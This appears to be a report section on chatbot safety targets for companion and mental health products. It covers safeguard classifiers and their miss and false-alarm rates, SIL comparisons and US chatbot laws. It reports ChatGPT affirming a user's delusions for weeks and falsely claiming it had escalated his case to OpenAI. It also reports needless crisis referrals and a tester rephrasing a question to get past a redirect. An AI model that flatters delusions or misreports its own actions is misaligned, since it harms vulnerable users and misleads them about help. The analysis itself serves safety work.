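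Test conditions also often differ from the product. OpenAI ran its tests on challenging prompts without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's usual system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in that prompt improved the results. These tests help developers find a model's weaknesses, but they may overstate the failure rate that users of the product face.

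Failure rates measured in live use tend to be too low, because an operator can count only the failures it detects. A tester who scripts a simulated user knows that the user is suicidal, but someone reading real logs has to infer it from the messages. A person who hides their intent or stops writing after a bad reply may look like any other user.

This difficulty may explain why GPT-5.5 Instant's emotional-reliance violations rose in simulated conversations, while OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses during online trials. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparity. Suppose that 0.03% of live messages show heightened attachment, as in October 2025, and that the failure rate on those messages rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, as in the simulations. Across all traffic, failures would rise from 1.5 to about 11 per million messages. A judge that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would produce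 1,000 false alarms per million, and random variation in that number would easily hide the roughly ten additional failures.

The simulated users may also have applied a kind of pressure that real users rarely do, in which case there were few failures to find in real conversations. An online trial could distinguish the two explanations only if OpenAI first identified the conversations with signs of attachment and compared the models on those.

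## Safeguards that watch the whole conversation

An operator can add a program, separate from the chat model, that checks each reply before the user sees it, or that watches the user's messages for signs of danger and steps in. If the chat model writes a harmful reply with probability p and the check misses a share m of those replies, the user receives a harmful reply with probability p × m.

That product is right only if m is the miss rate on the replies this particular model gets wrong. Developers usually measure m on a separate test set. The result will look too good if the check tends to fail in the same situations as the model.

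### Two 99% layers

Suppose two layers each handle 99% of dangerous situations correctly. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of those situations, so the pair is 99.99% reliable.

Now let c be the chance that both fail for a shared reason, such as a slang term for suicide that neither recognizes. In all other situations, each layer fails independently with probability r. Each layer's own failure rate is then c + (1 − c)r, and the chance that both fail is

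c + (1 − c)r².

The table keeps each layer at 99% and varies only the shared part.

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | Both layers fail | Reliability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 99.50% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% |

If only a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, the pair fails about 11 times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

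Layers can fail together even without a common flaw. Suppose 2 in 100 dangerous situations are hard, and each layer independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each layer would be 99% reliable, but two layers would both fail in 0.5% of situations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing the general result that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. It also describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks. All 15 measurable pairs were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, and almost all of the correlation disappeared when the testers grouped cases by difficulty. At a correlation of 0.30, two 99% reliable layers would both fail in about 0.31% of situations.

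*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. A check built on another strong language model may therefore miss the same problems that the chat model misses.

### Ash's two systems

A safeguard can lower the hazard, the user's exposure, the correlation between failures, or the *severity*, the amount of damage a dangerous moment does. A classifier that reads the conversation so far lowers the hazard if it blocks harmful replies before the user sees them. If it detects users in danger, it can also lower the severity by getting them help sooner.

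Ash, the mental health chatbot, runs two systems side by side. The main one is the chat model, which its developers trained to recognize suicide and self-harm risk and to give crisis resources in its replies. The other is a classifier that monitors the user's messages without seeing the model's replies or internal state. Its first stage flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model then rejects false alarms. A confirmed risk triggers a banner with crisis resources and a route to human support, as well as closer monitoring of Ash's replies for up to five turns.

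The classifier and the chat model can catch different things. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier was not triggered, but the chat model recognized the meaning and gave crisis resources.

The counts from the Ash audit imply that the classifier missed about 15% of the conversations with a known risk, and that Ash's own replies made up for nearly all of those misses. It is still unknown whether the two systems fail independently, because the audit sent only the classifier's misses to the psychologists. Researchers would also need to know how often Ash's replies left out crisis resources when the classifier caught the risk.

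### What CompanionGuard catches and misses

Ash's classifier checks for suicide and self-harm. Companion products also need to check for harms in the relationship itself, such as manipulation or unhealthy attachment, which often depend on earlier messages. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this kind of check in a small feasibility study. A general-purpose model checked every message and reply for signs of one-sided attachment, using the full preceding dialogue.

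CompanionGuard, the safeguard in *CompanionSafe*, is a small model made for this job. It reads the dialogue and the companion's latest reply, then labels the reply safe or assigns it to one of 13 kinds of harm. The researchers built its training data from dialogues that had failed in CompanionEval. For each one, they located the first harmful turn and made two examples:

- the dialogue up to the reply just before that turn, labelled safe
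- the dialogue up to and including the harmful reply, labelled unsafe

CompanionGuard's training data leaves out everything after the first harmful turn in a dialogue. Each dialogue supplies an unsafe example that ends with that turn and a safe example that ends one turn earlier, unless the dialogue failed at turn 1, in which case it supplies only the unsafe example. Because the two examples differ by a single turn, the training teaches CompanionGuard to react to the harmful reply and not to the general tone of a troubled conversation. This method gave a false-alarm rate of 27.05%, compared with 45.90% for training on whole dialogues.

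CompanionGuard scored a *macro-F1* of 68.3 out of 100 on 857 test examples. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the 13 harms and the safe class. Claude Sonnet 5 came next at 57.2, and the best existing guard model scored 37.4.

CompanionGuard's published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it still missed 138 of 528 harmful replies, or 26%, and flagged 89 of 329 safe ones. At those rates, it would cut the hazard by about three-quarters but also block more than a quarter of safe replies. Its F1 for identifying disregard, which includes dismissing a user's distress, was only 24, though some of those errors may be replies that it flagged under another category.

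CompanionGuard did much worse on real companion conversations. CompanionHarm, an outside dataset, contains 1,391 dialogues, 420 of them harmful. CompanionGuard's published scores imply that it missed 287 of the harmful dialogues, or 68%. Its accuracy was 73.5%, but a program that labeled every dialogue safe would have scored 69.8%.

Some of its errors on the first test may be disagreements about the standard. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each dialogue by looking for one specific behaviour. When the same model classified the test examples under the general list of harms, it matched those labels only 72% of the time. A "safe" example could also contain a harm that the labelling judge was not looking for, so flagging it would be correct even though the test would count it as a false alarm.

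### What to do after a flag

An operator can respond to a flag by *routing* the conversation to a safer model, which lowers the hazard. The choice of model can matter a lot. In seven-turn CompanionEval dialogues, failure rates ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. 404 Media reported that Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed them. But the safest model depends on the type of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest overall, failed the infidelity tests more than three times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

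The gain also depends on how many at-risk turns the router detects. If the usual model fails on 20% of at-risk turns, the safer one fails on 2%, and the router detects 90% of those turns, the failure rate on them falls to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. More than half of the remaining failures come from the turns the router missed.

These comparisons cover models that handled the whole conversation. A model that takes over at turn 150 inherits the history, including any delusion the previous model endorsed. *DelusionEval* put models in much the same position, and they discouraged self-harm less often when they saw more of the history. Routing can also make failures more correlated, because a single flaw in the safer model would affect every at-risk user at once.

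*Crisis resources*, such as a hotline number, lower the severity but not the hazard, since a hotline banner can appear above a harmful reply. The evidence for them in chatbots is mostly about whether users receive them. The Ash audit counted this, but not whether users called or what happened next, and the Raine case shows that a user can receive resources and still come to harm. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Whiteside argued that chatbots should act as "bridges" to human support and practical tools. Whiteside also wants them to block information about suicide methods every time, because restricting access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention. These recommendations are expert opinion about chatbots, though they draw on wider experience of suicide prevention.

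*Breaks and session limits* lower exposure, provided the user doesn't open another chat. After a study of heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. OpenAI has since added break reminders, but they would hardly change exposure if most people dismissed them. OpenAI could measure the effect by showing reminders to a random half of long-session users and counting the turns each group takes over the following week.

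A *fresh context* means starting a new chat without the old history. It lowers the hazard even if the user keeps talking for just as long. In the earlier example, the model's hazard is 1 in 10,000 for the first 50 turns and 1 in 1,000 after that. One 200-turn chat has a 14.4% chance of a harmful reply, while four 50-turn chats have a combined chance of 2.0%. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recommends nudging users towards new chats for this reason. Nobody has measured how well such nudges work.

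The example assumes that the conversation history causes the rise in hazard. If the user's situation causes it instead, that situation will still be there in the next chat. A reset also removes warning signs, a gap OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to fill. Activation capping might keep the model's behavior stable without discarding anything, but the evidence for that is still limited.

*Limits on what enters memory* stop a stored note from undoing a reset. They lower the hazard in later conversations and the correlation between one user's conversations, because a false premise no longer affects all of them. In the tests with personal agents, these limits let many claims through, so operators also need a way to delete stored notes.

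*Human review* can lower the severity if someone reaches the user in time. It can also lower the correlation between users, because a reviewer who traces several bad chats to one badly written character can fix that character for everyone. The Ash audit shows that clinicians can tell real risks from false alarms, but they did so afterwards, and a review weeks later helps only future users.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

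In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks, in a conversation that ran to 300 hours and more than a million words. Brooks stopped believing them with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

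Adler (2025) obtained the full transcripts with Brooks's permission and reports, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and released them publicly. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the figure for agreement comes from a sample of 200 messages.

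Adler ran the classifiers after the event, and OpenAI has not said whether it was running them on live chats at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The percentages don't measure danger by themselves, because a classifier for agreement will flag many harmless chats. Still, someone could have looked into a chat that showed agreement about saving the world in nearly every message over hundreds of hours.

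Brooks's attempts to get human help also failed. When he realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it wrote that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a deeply troubling experience" with a severe psychological impact. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He tried twice more, with no sign that anyone had engaged with the details.

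OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved responses to people in distress, strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging users to take breaks.

Detection lowers risk only if something happens as a result. Let s be the share of dangerous conversations that a system flags, a the chance that a flag leads to action in time, and e the chance that the action prevents the harm. The remaining risk is the original risk times

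1 − s × a × e.

If a is zero, the safeguard removes no risk, however good the classifier is. With s at 99%, a at 50% and e at 80%, it removes 40% of the risk. A perfect classifier would still remove only 40%, but acting on 90% of flags would remove 71%. The false promise of escalation may have been worse than no response, since a user who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

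### False alarms when danger is rare

Acting on every flag would be easy if most flags were correct. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. On Verily's 1,800 simulated messages, the filter caught 99.0% of crises and correctly passed 99.2% of the other messages. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, it caught 98.2% of crises and passed 85.9% of the rest. OpenAI's general moderation model flagged far fewer of Verily's messages, catching only 41.9% of crises but passing 99.9% of the rest.

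Suppose that 500 messages in a million come from someone at risk, which matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts. The filters would then perform as follows:

| Per million messages | Verily filter, own test rates | Verily filter, outside test rates | OpenAI moderation, Verily test rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk messages caught | 495 | 491 | 210 |
| At-risk messages missed | 5 | 9 | 290 |
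| False alarms | about 8,000 | about 141,000 | about 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 1 in 17 | 1 in 288 | 1 in 6 |

Nelson and colleagues calculate that 71.6% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct if 2% of messages came from people in crisis, but only about 6% would be correct if 0.05% did. They conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms when crises are that rare, and that humans need to check the alerts.

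Actual use would probably produce more false alarms than the first column shows. The harmless messages in Verily's test were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Companion users write about break-ups, grief and bad days, often with dark humour. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Adler's general warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. That warning also applies to Verily and Ash.

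False alarms were also a problem in Ash's audit of real conversations. In the random sample of 600, the language-model judge flagged all six conversations that involved a risk and five that didn't. Under September's looser rule, most of the conversations sent to the psychologists contained no risk. The psychologists couldn't keep up, so the researchers tightened the rule for December. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, since it would also have sent all three of September's failures for review, and none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags was a failure.

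### Interrupted support, privacy and sudden changes

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a safeguard around rules that two trainee clinical psychologists defined and finalized. A language model answers factual questions about the message and the reply, and the rules turn those answers into a verdict. If an answer is uncertain, the system assumes the more dangerous possibility. When it blocks a reply, it sends a fallback message instead, so a false alarm can deprive the user of a useful reply.

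The researchers tested the system on 500 health-related prompts that sound risky but that most guard models on a panel had judged harmless. A revision to the system raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. Of the 50 extra blocks, a net six came from changes to the rules and the rest from rewording the questions to the language model. The clinicians saw the drawback of the cautious default and chose to keep it, although there is no evidence on whether it catches crises that a less cautious one would miss.

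A plain language-model judge raised fewer false crisis alarms than the rules did (28.4% against 48.1%). But it marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. In 54 of those 55 cases, the same model correctly found the resource when asked whether the reply contained one. A product that acted on these judgments would keep repeating hotline numbers to people who had just received them.

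Blocking a conversation also ends any good it was doing. A comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The data are from late 2021, and such reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, a safeguard that cuts off many conversations with distressed people to stop a few harmful replies could plausibly do more harm than good.

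Monitoring whole conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, and false alarms increase the intrusion. At the Verily filter's test rates, reviewers who checked every flag would read about 8,000 private messages per million from people who were not at risk. The Ash researchers limited the intrusion by using only de-identified chats from users who had agreed to research. That works for an audit, but a reviewer who needs to help someone urgently must be able to reach that person. Users who know that strangers may read their messages may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

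Many safeguards also change how a companion behaves. Routing to another model, starting a fresh context or using a fixed crisis script can make a familiar character sound like a stranger just when the user has disclosed something painful. Someone with few other people to talk to may take that as rejection. Ash's banner avoids part of the problem because it appears separately from the reply, so the chat model can continue in its usual voice. Companion operators could do the same and reserve more disruptive steps, such as changing models, for flags that a slower check has confirmed.

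## Setting reliability targets for companions and assistants

Safeguards that interrupt people have drawbacks, so an operator has to decide how rare harmful replies need to be. One way is to choose how many serious harms a year would be tolerable among a million users, then work back to the failure rate that keeps the product within that limit.

Let T be the tolerated number of serious harms per million users a year, A the average number of at-risk turns per user a year, m the share of harmful replies that the safeguards miss, and g the chance that a harmful reply causes serious harm once it reaches the user. If the model fails on a share p of at-risk turns, the expected number of serious harms is

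1,000,000 × A × p × m × g.

Setting this equal to T and solving for p gives the target:

p = T / (1,000,000 × A × m × g).

Any product that sometimes fails has a tolerated number of serious harms, even if no one has worked it out. Writing that number down feels wrong, and many operators would rather not do it.

### An assistant and a companion

The table applies the formula to two imaginary products.

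| Input | Assistant | Companion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated serious harms per million users a year (T) | 10 | 10 | A choice |
| Turns per user a day | 10 | 100 | Assumption |
| Share of turns that are at-risk | 0.05% | 0.5% | OpenAI's 2025 estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts; ten times that for the companion |
| At-risk turns per user a year (A) | 1.8 | 182.5 | Calculated |
| Harmful replies the safeguards miss (m) | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | Close to CompanionGuard's miss rate on its own test |
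| Harmful replies that cause serious harm (g) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | A guess |
| **Highest failure rate on at-risk turns (p)** | **1 in 456** | **1 in 45,600** | Calculated |

The companion has to be 100 times as reliable as the assistant, because its users take ten times as many turns and each turn is ten times as likely to be at risk. A model that is safe enough for an assistant may therefore be far from safe enough for a companion built on it.

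Doubling A, m or g halves the permitted failure rate, and doubling T doubles it, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table shows the effect of changing one companion input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Most lenient target | Strictest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful reply causes serious harm | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 456 | 1 in 456,000 |
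| Share of turns that are at-risk | 0.05% to 5% | 1 in 4,560 | 1 in 456,000 |
| Tolerated serious harms | 100 to 1 | 1 in 4,560 | 1 in 456,000 |
| Harmful replies the safeguards miss | 10% to 70% | 1 in 18,300 | 1 in 128,000 |

The chance of serious harm affects the answer most, by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has measured it, and doing so would require determining which harms the chatbot caused. An operator can avoid this problem by setting a limit on harmful replies instead of harms. In both examples, ten serious harms per million users a year correspond to 1,000 harmful replies that get past the safeguards. An operator can at least try to count those replies, and it would have to defend the figure of 1,000 in public.

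The limit also has to protect individuals, because at-risk turns are concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose one of the assistant's users has 200 at-risk turns in a year. At the target rate, a harmful reply gets past the safeguards in 1 of every 1,825 at-risk turns, so this person has up to an 11% chance of receiving at least one. Holding that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of no more than 1 in 5,000, and the assistant's operator should adopt this stricter figure. The companion's target is already strict enough, because its average user has nearly 200 at-risk turns.

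### Five hundred failures in a billion messages

A target that sounds strict can still allow many failures at scale. If 0.05% of messages are at-risk, a billion messages include 500,000 at-risk ones. A model that is 99.9% reliable on those fails on 500, and one that is 99.99% reliable fails on 50. If a billion ChatGPT users each sent ten messages a week, 99.9% reliability would mean 5,000 failures a week before any safeguards.

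A target for all messages would be much weaker than one for at-risk messages. The model could be safe on 99.99% of all messages and still fail on a fifth of the at-risk ones.

These counts depend on OpenAI's rough estimate of 0.05%. If the true share were 0.1%, the number of failures would double with no change in the model.

### A separate target for each kind of harm

The calculation so far works for replies that can do grave harm at once but works poorly for other harms, so an operator needs separate targets. The limits in this table are invented.

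| Kind of harm | Example | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave and immediate | Encouraging suicide | Harmful replies that get past the safeguards | 1,000 per million users a year, and a 1% yearly chance for a user with 200 at-risk turns |
| Builds up over time | Growing dependence on the companion | Share of users whose trend worsens, compared with a similar group | 0.5 percentage points above the comparison group |
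| Repairable | A wrong date, or a hotline number nobody needed | Average error rate after corrections | 2% of replies |

Separate limits prevent trade-offs between the kinds. A developer that halves its rate of wrong dates gets no extra allowance for encouraging suicide.

A trend measure based on average use can miss a sharp rise among a few users. Suppose a companion has 10,000 users who each take 30 turns a day. Over three months, 300 of them rise to 200 turns a day, while the rest fall to just under 25. The average is still 30, but a count of users whose daily turns have more than tripled would find the 300, or 3% of the total.

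Heavy use isn't harm in itself, and some people would talk more after a bereavement or a move whatever the product did. The operator could therefore give a random group of new users a version with less flattery or no memory. If 2% of that group also triple their use, the main version adds one percentage point, which is over the limit. With about 3,800 users in each group, the operator would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so this target is much easier to verify than the one for grave harm.

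The trend measure misses some people. Someone who takes 200 turns a day from the first week shows no rise, so the operator also needs a limit on the number of turns per day. Users who leave in distress drop out of the data. A better measure would add the signs that Morrin and colleagues suggest, such as lost sleep and a strong urge to continue.

Setting the boundaries between the kinds of harm is harder than setting the limits. An operator scoring a reply can't know whether a correction will come in time, so it should judge the reply by what the user could do before a correction arrives. Under that rule, a wrong dose counts as grave and a wrong date usually doesn't. Some replies belong in two groups. If a companion tells a suicidal user that their friends don't care, the reply is immediately dangerous and also deepens the user's isolation.

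### ChatGPT for Teens and the 95% threshold

At least one outside evaluator, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, already requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute doesn't demand perfection because humans also make mistakes. The institute bases its overall rating on the severity and likelihood of each harm rather than an average, which could let strengths in some areas offset "failures in life-or-death ones". A severe harm counts as a high risk even if it is unlikely, and as an unacceptable risk if it occurs even infrequently.

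In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute applied this method to protections that OpenAI had announced in August for users aged 13 to 17. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The researchers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the protections launched and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service.

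| Share of the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT fell below the 95% threshold for three of the five severe harms tested: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect impaired reality. For suicide and self-harm, it gave some resource 88% of the time both before and after the launch.

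The shortfall is too large to be chance. If the prompts count as independent tests, the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 68% to 80%. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, but the fall in hotline referrals probably isn't. The new protections may not have caused the fall in referrals, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as the Institute acknowledges. The Institute also didn't calculate how well its raters agreed.

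OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This objection mainly concerns the alerts to parents, which never arrived in a test with more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI told the Institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours first, and the Institute replied that some had been linked that long. The delay doesn't obviously explain the missing referrals. The same report notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

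Missing a referral is also different from encouraging suicide, and the Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm. A 95% threshold would allow 25,000 failures in the 500,000 at-risk messages above, which may be tolerable for missed referrals but not for replies that encourage suicide. Even if none of the 390 mental health prompts got a reply that facilitated harm, by the rule of three the test would only rule out rates above about 0.8%, more than three times the assistant's target.

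Referrals are also an exception to judging a conversation by its worst turn, because a user may need the hotline number only once, as long as it arrives early enough. Missed referrals cluster by subject, so a teenager who writes several worrying messages about one subject may never get a resource, though they almost certainly would if misses were independent. On depression prompts that warranted a resource, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. At 3%, someone who sent ten such messages would have about a 74% chance of never seeing a hotline number. A referral target should therefore apply to each condition separately.

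### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers already base reliability targets on how much harm is tolerable. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Such a system might close a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Each occasion on which the system has to act is called a *demand*.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
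|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The per-demand figures apply to systems that rarely have to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the boundary at one demand a year. The hourly figures apply to systems that act more often or all the time.

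For a system that rarely has to act, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the basic formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

Here the hazard rate is the frequency of accidents, not the chance of a first harmful turn. Suppose the pressure gets too high once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an accident once in 20,000 years. The safety system can then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is within the SIL 3 range. The chatbot calculation has the same form, with at-risk turns as the demands.

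The same target can match different SILs depending on the unit. After safeguards, the companion can fail on no more than 1 in 182,500 at-risk turns, which is stricter than SIL 4. But its limit of 1,000 harmful replies per million users a year equals one per 8.8 million hours, which is only SIL 2. If the average user spends an hour a day with the companion and only those hours count, the limit is one per 365,000 hours, or SIL 1. An operator could truthfully cite any of these levels, so a claim that a chatbot "meets SIL 2" would mean little without the unit.

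The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how much a reliability figure depends on its assumptions. Its example system has three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The initial calculation gives one failure in 777 demands. A larger allowance for faults that affect several sensors at once raises the rate to one in 717. Also assuming that tests miss some hidden faults raises it to one in 295. The example assumes that 10% of valve faults affect both valves, and by its formula those faults cause about 90% of the pair's failures. A chatbot operator should be just as cautious about assuming that a second filter will catch what the first misses, or that a clean test means there are no hidden faults.

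The comparison has several limits. The association's formulas cover random hardware failures, for which engineers have failure rates from similar parts. A chatbot has no stable failure rate, because a model update, a new character or a stored note can change it suddenly. Clinicians also often disagree about whether a reply was safe, whereas people rarely dispute whether a valve closed.

Unlike pressure in a pipe, users also adapt to the system's responses. One of the Institute's testers played a 13-year-old who self-harms. When ChatGPT redirected a dangerous question, the tester asked again, first saying it was for a school project and then presenting it as a question about cooking. The product can also affect the number of demands, since people may confide more in a companion that responds well.

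Omron's formula also holds only if the protection is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects. A companion can violate this condition if it encourages a user's isolation for months, because it may then help cause the crisis it has to handle.

Even for machinery, a failure rate is only part of the evidence. ABB, an engineering company, says that showing a system has reached its level is "far more than a quantitative exercise". Its method also covers how the operator identified the hazards and set the requirements. Chatbot developers could copy that part even without a stable failure rate.

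### What current rules require

US states began to regulate companion chatbots in 2025. *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani) and *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026) outline several of the laws. *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (MultiState) covers the Oregon and Washington laws, and *The Rest of the West* (Future of Privacy Forum) gives their starting dates.

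| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect and address suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Keep a crisis protocol, remind known minors to take breaks, report yearly from July 2027 |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Keep a suicide prevention protocol, prevent simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors |
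| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Keep protocols for suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, remind minors hourly |
| Nebraska's LB 525 and Idaho's SB 1297 | 1 July 2027 | Meet safety and transparency duties |

None of these duties sets a numerical failure rate. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani.

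The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a protocol that misses a quarter of at-risk users and one that misses one in a thousand could both satisfy the bill's wording.

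The annual reports won't show the difference, because operators must state how many crisis referrals they issued but not how many users needed one. A figure of 100,000 referrals could mean that a company reached nearly everyone at risk or only a fifth of them. Needless referrals would also raise the count. The law restricts the report to the listed items, so an operator that wanted to disclose its miss rate would have to publish it elsewhere. SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

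Even a numerical requirement can be hard to apply. SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours when a known minor continues to use a companion. The Institute's testers saw no reminders in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT's reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single chat. A court would have to decide whether separate chats count as continued use and whether ChatGPT meets the law's definition of a companion.

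Newer laws regulate design more directly. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Oregon and Washington extended their rules to cover how products are designed and how they keep users engaged. California passed further laws in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports limits on chatbot sessions, and *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (Education Week, 2026) reports penalties for companies that harm children. Session limits at least restrict exposure, one of the inputs to the target calculation.

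The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. It does not set a maximum failure rate for chatbot replies.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) comes close to setting a target of zero. It would ban companion features for minors that encourage suicide or self-harm "at any point" in an interaction, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Read literally, the bill would treat a single harmful reply as a violation. It would also stop companions from using personal or health information from a minor's earlier sessions. That would keep out many harmful premises, but it could also prevent a chatbot from remembering that a teenager had mentioned suicide in an earlier session.

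In November 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal *duty of care* in *It's Time for Accountability*. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and show reasonable care by running safety evaluations and publishing the results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It argues that such a duty could have led OpenAI to find and fix the missed referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before release.

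The proposal sets no failure rate either, but a company that had published a target, tested against it and acted on the results would have evidence of reasonable care. A company that had never estimated its failure rate would find reasonable care harder to show. Testing before release also matters because compensation may come too late. Character.AI, a companion company facing claims that its products contributed to teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

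### The case against a number

A strict target can make a chatbot refuse or interrupt too much. If CompanionGuard's false-alarm rate on its own test held in everyday use, it would block about 27 safe replies a day for someone who takes 100 turns. Everyday chat is probably easier to classify, so the real number should be lower. Needless crisis referrals are a milder version of the problem. The psychiatrists judged that none of the Institute's 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. Teenagers who keep seeing referrals they don't need may stop reading them. A target that limits missed crises therefore also needs to limit false alarms and count abandoning a distressed user as a failure.

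Even with both limits, a target can leave out the good a product does. Suppose a companion prevents 50 serious harms per million users a year and causes 10, for a net benefit of 40. A stricter filter halves the harms the companion causes but drives away so many people that the harms prevented fall to 40. The net benefit drops to 35, although the product now meets a tougher target. This is a good argument for considering benefits when choosing T, but not for letting good replies offset a dangerous one. Nobody has measured how many harms companions prevent, so an operator that relies on this argument should have to produce evidence for its figure.

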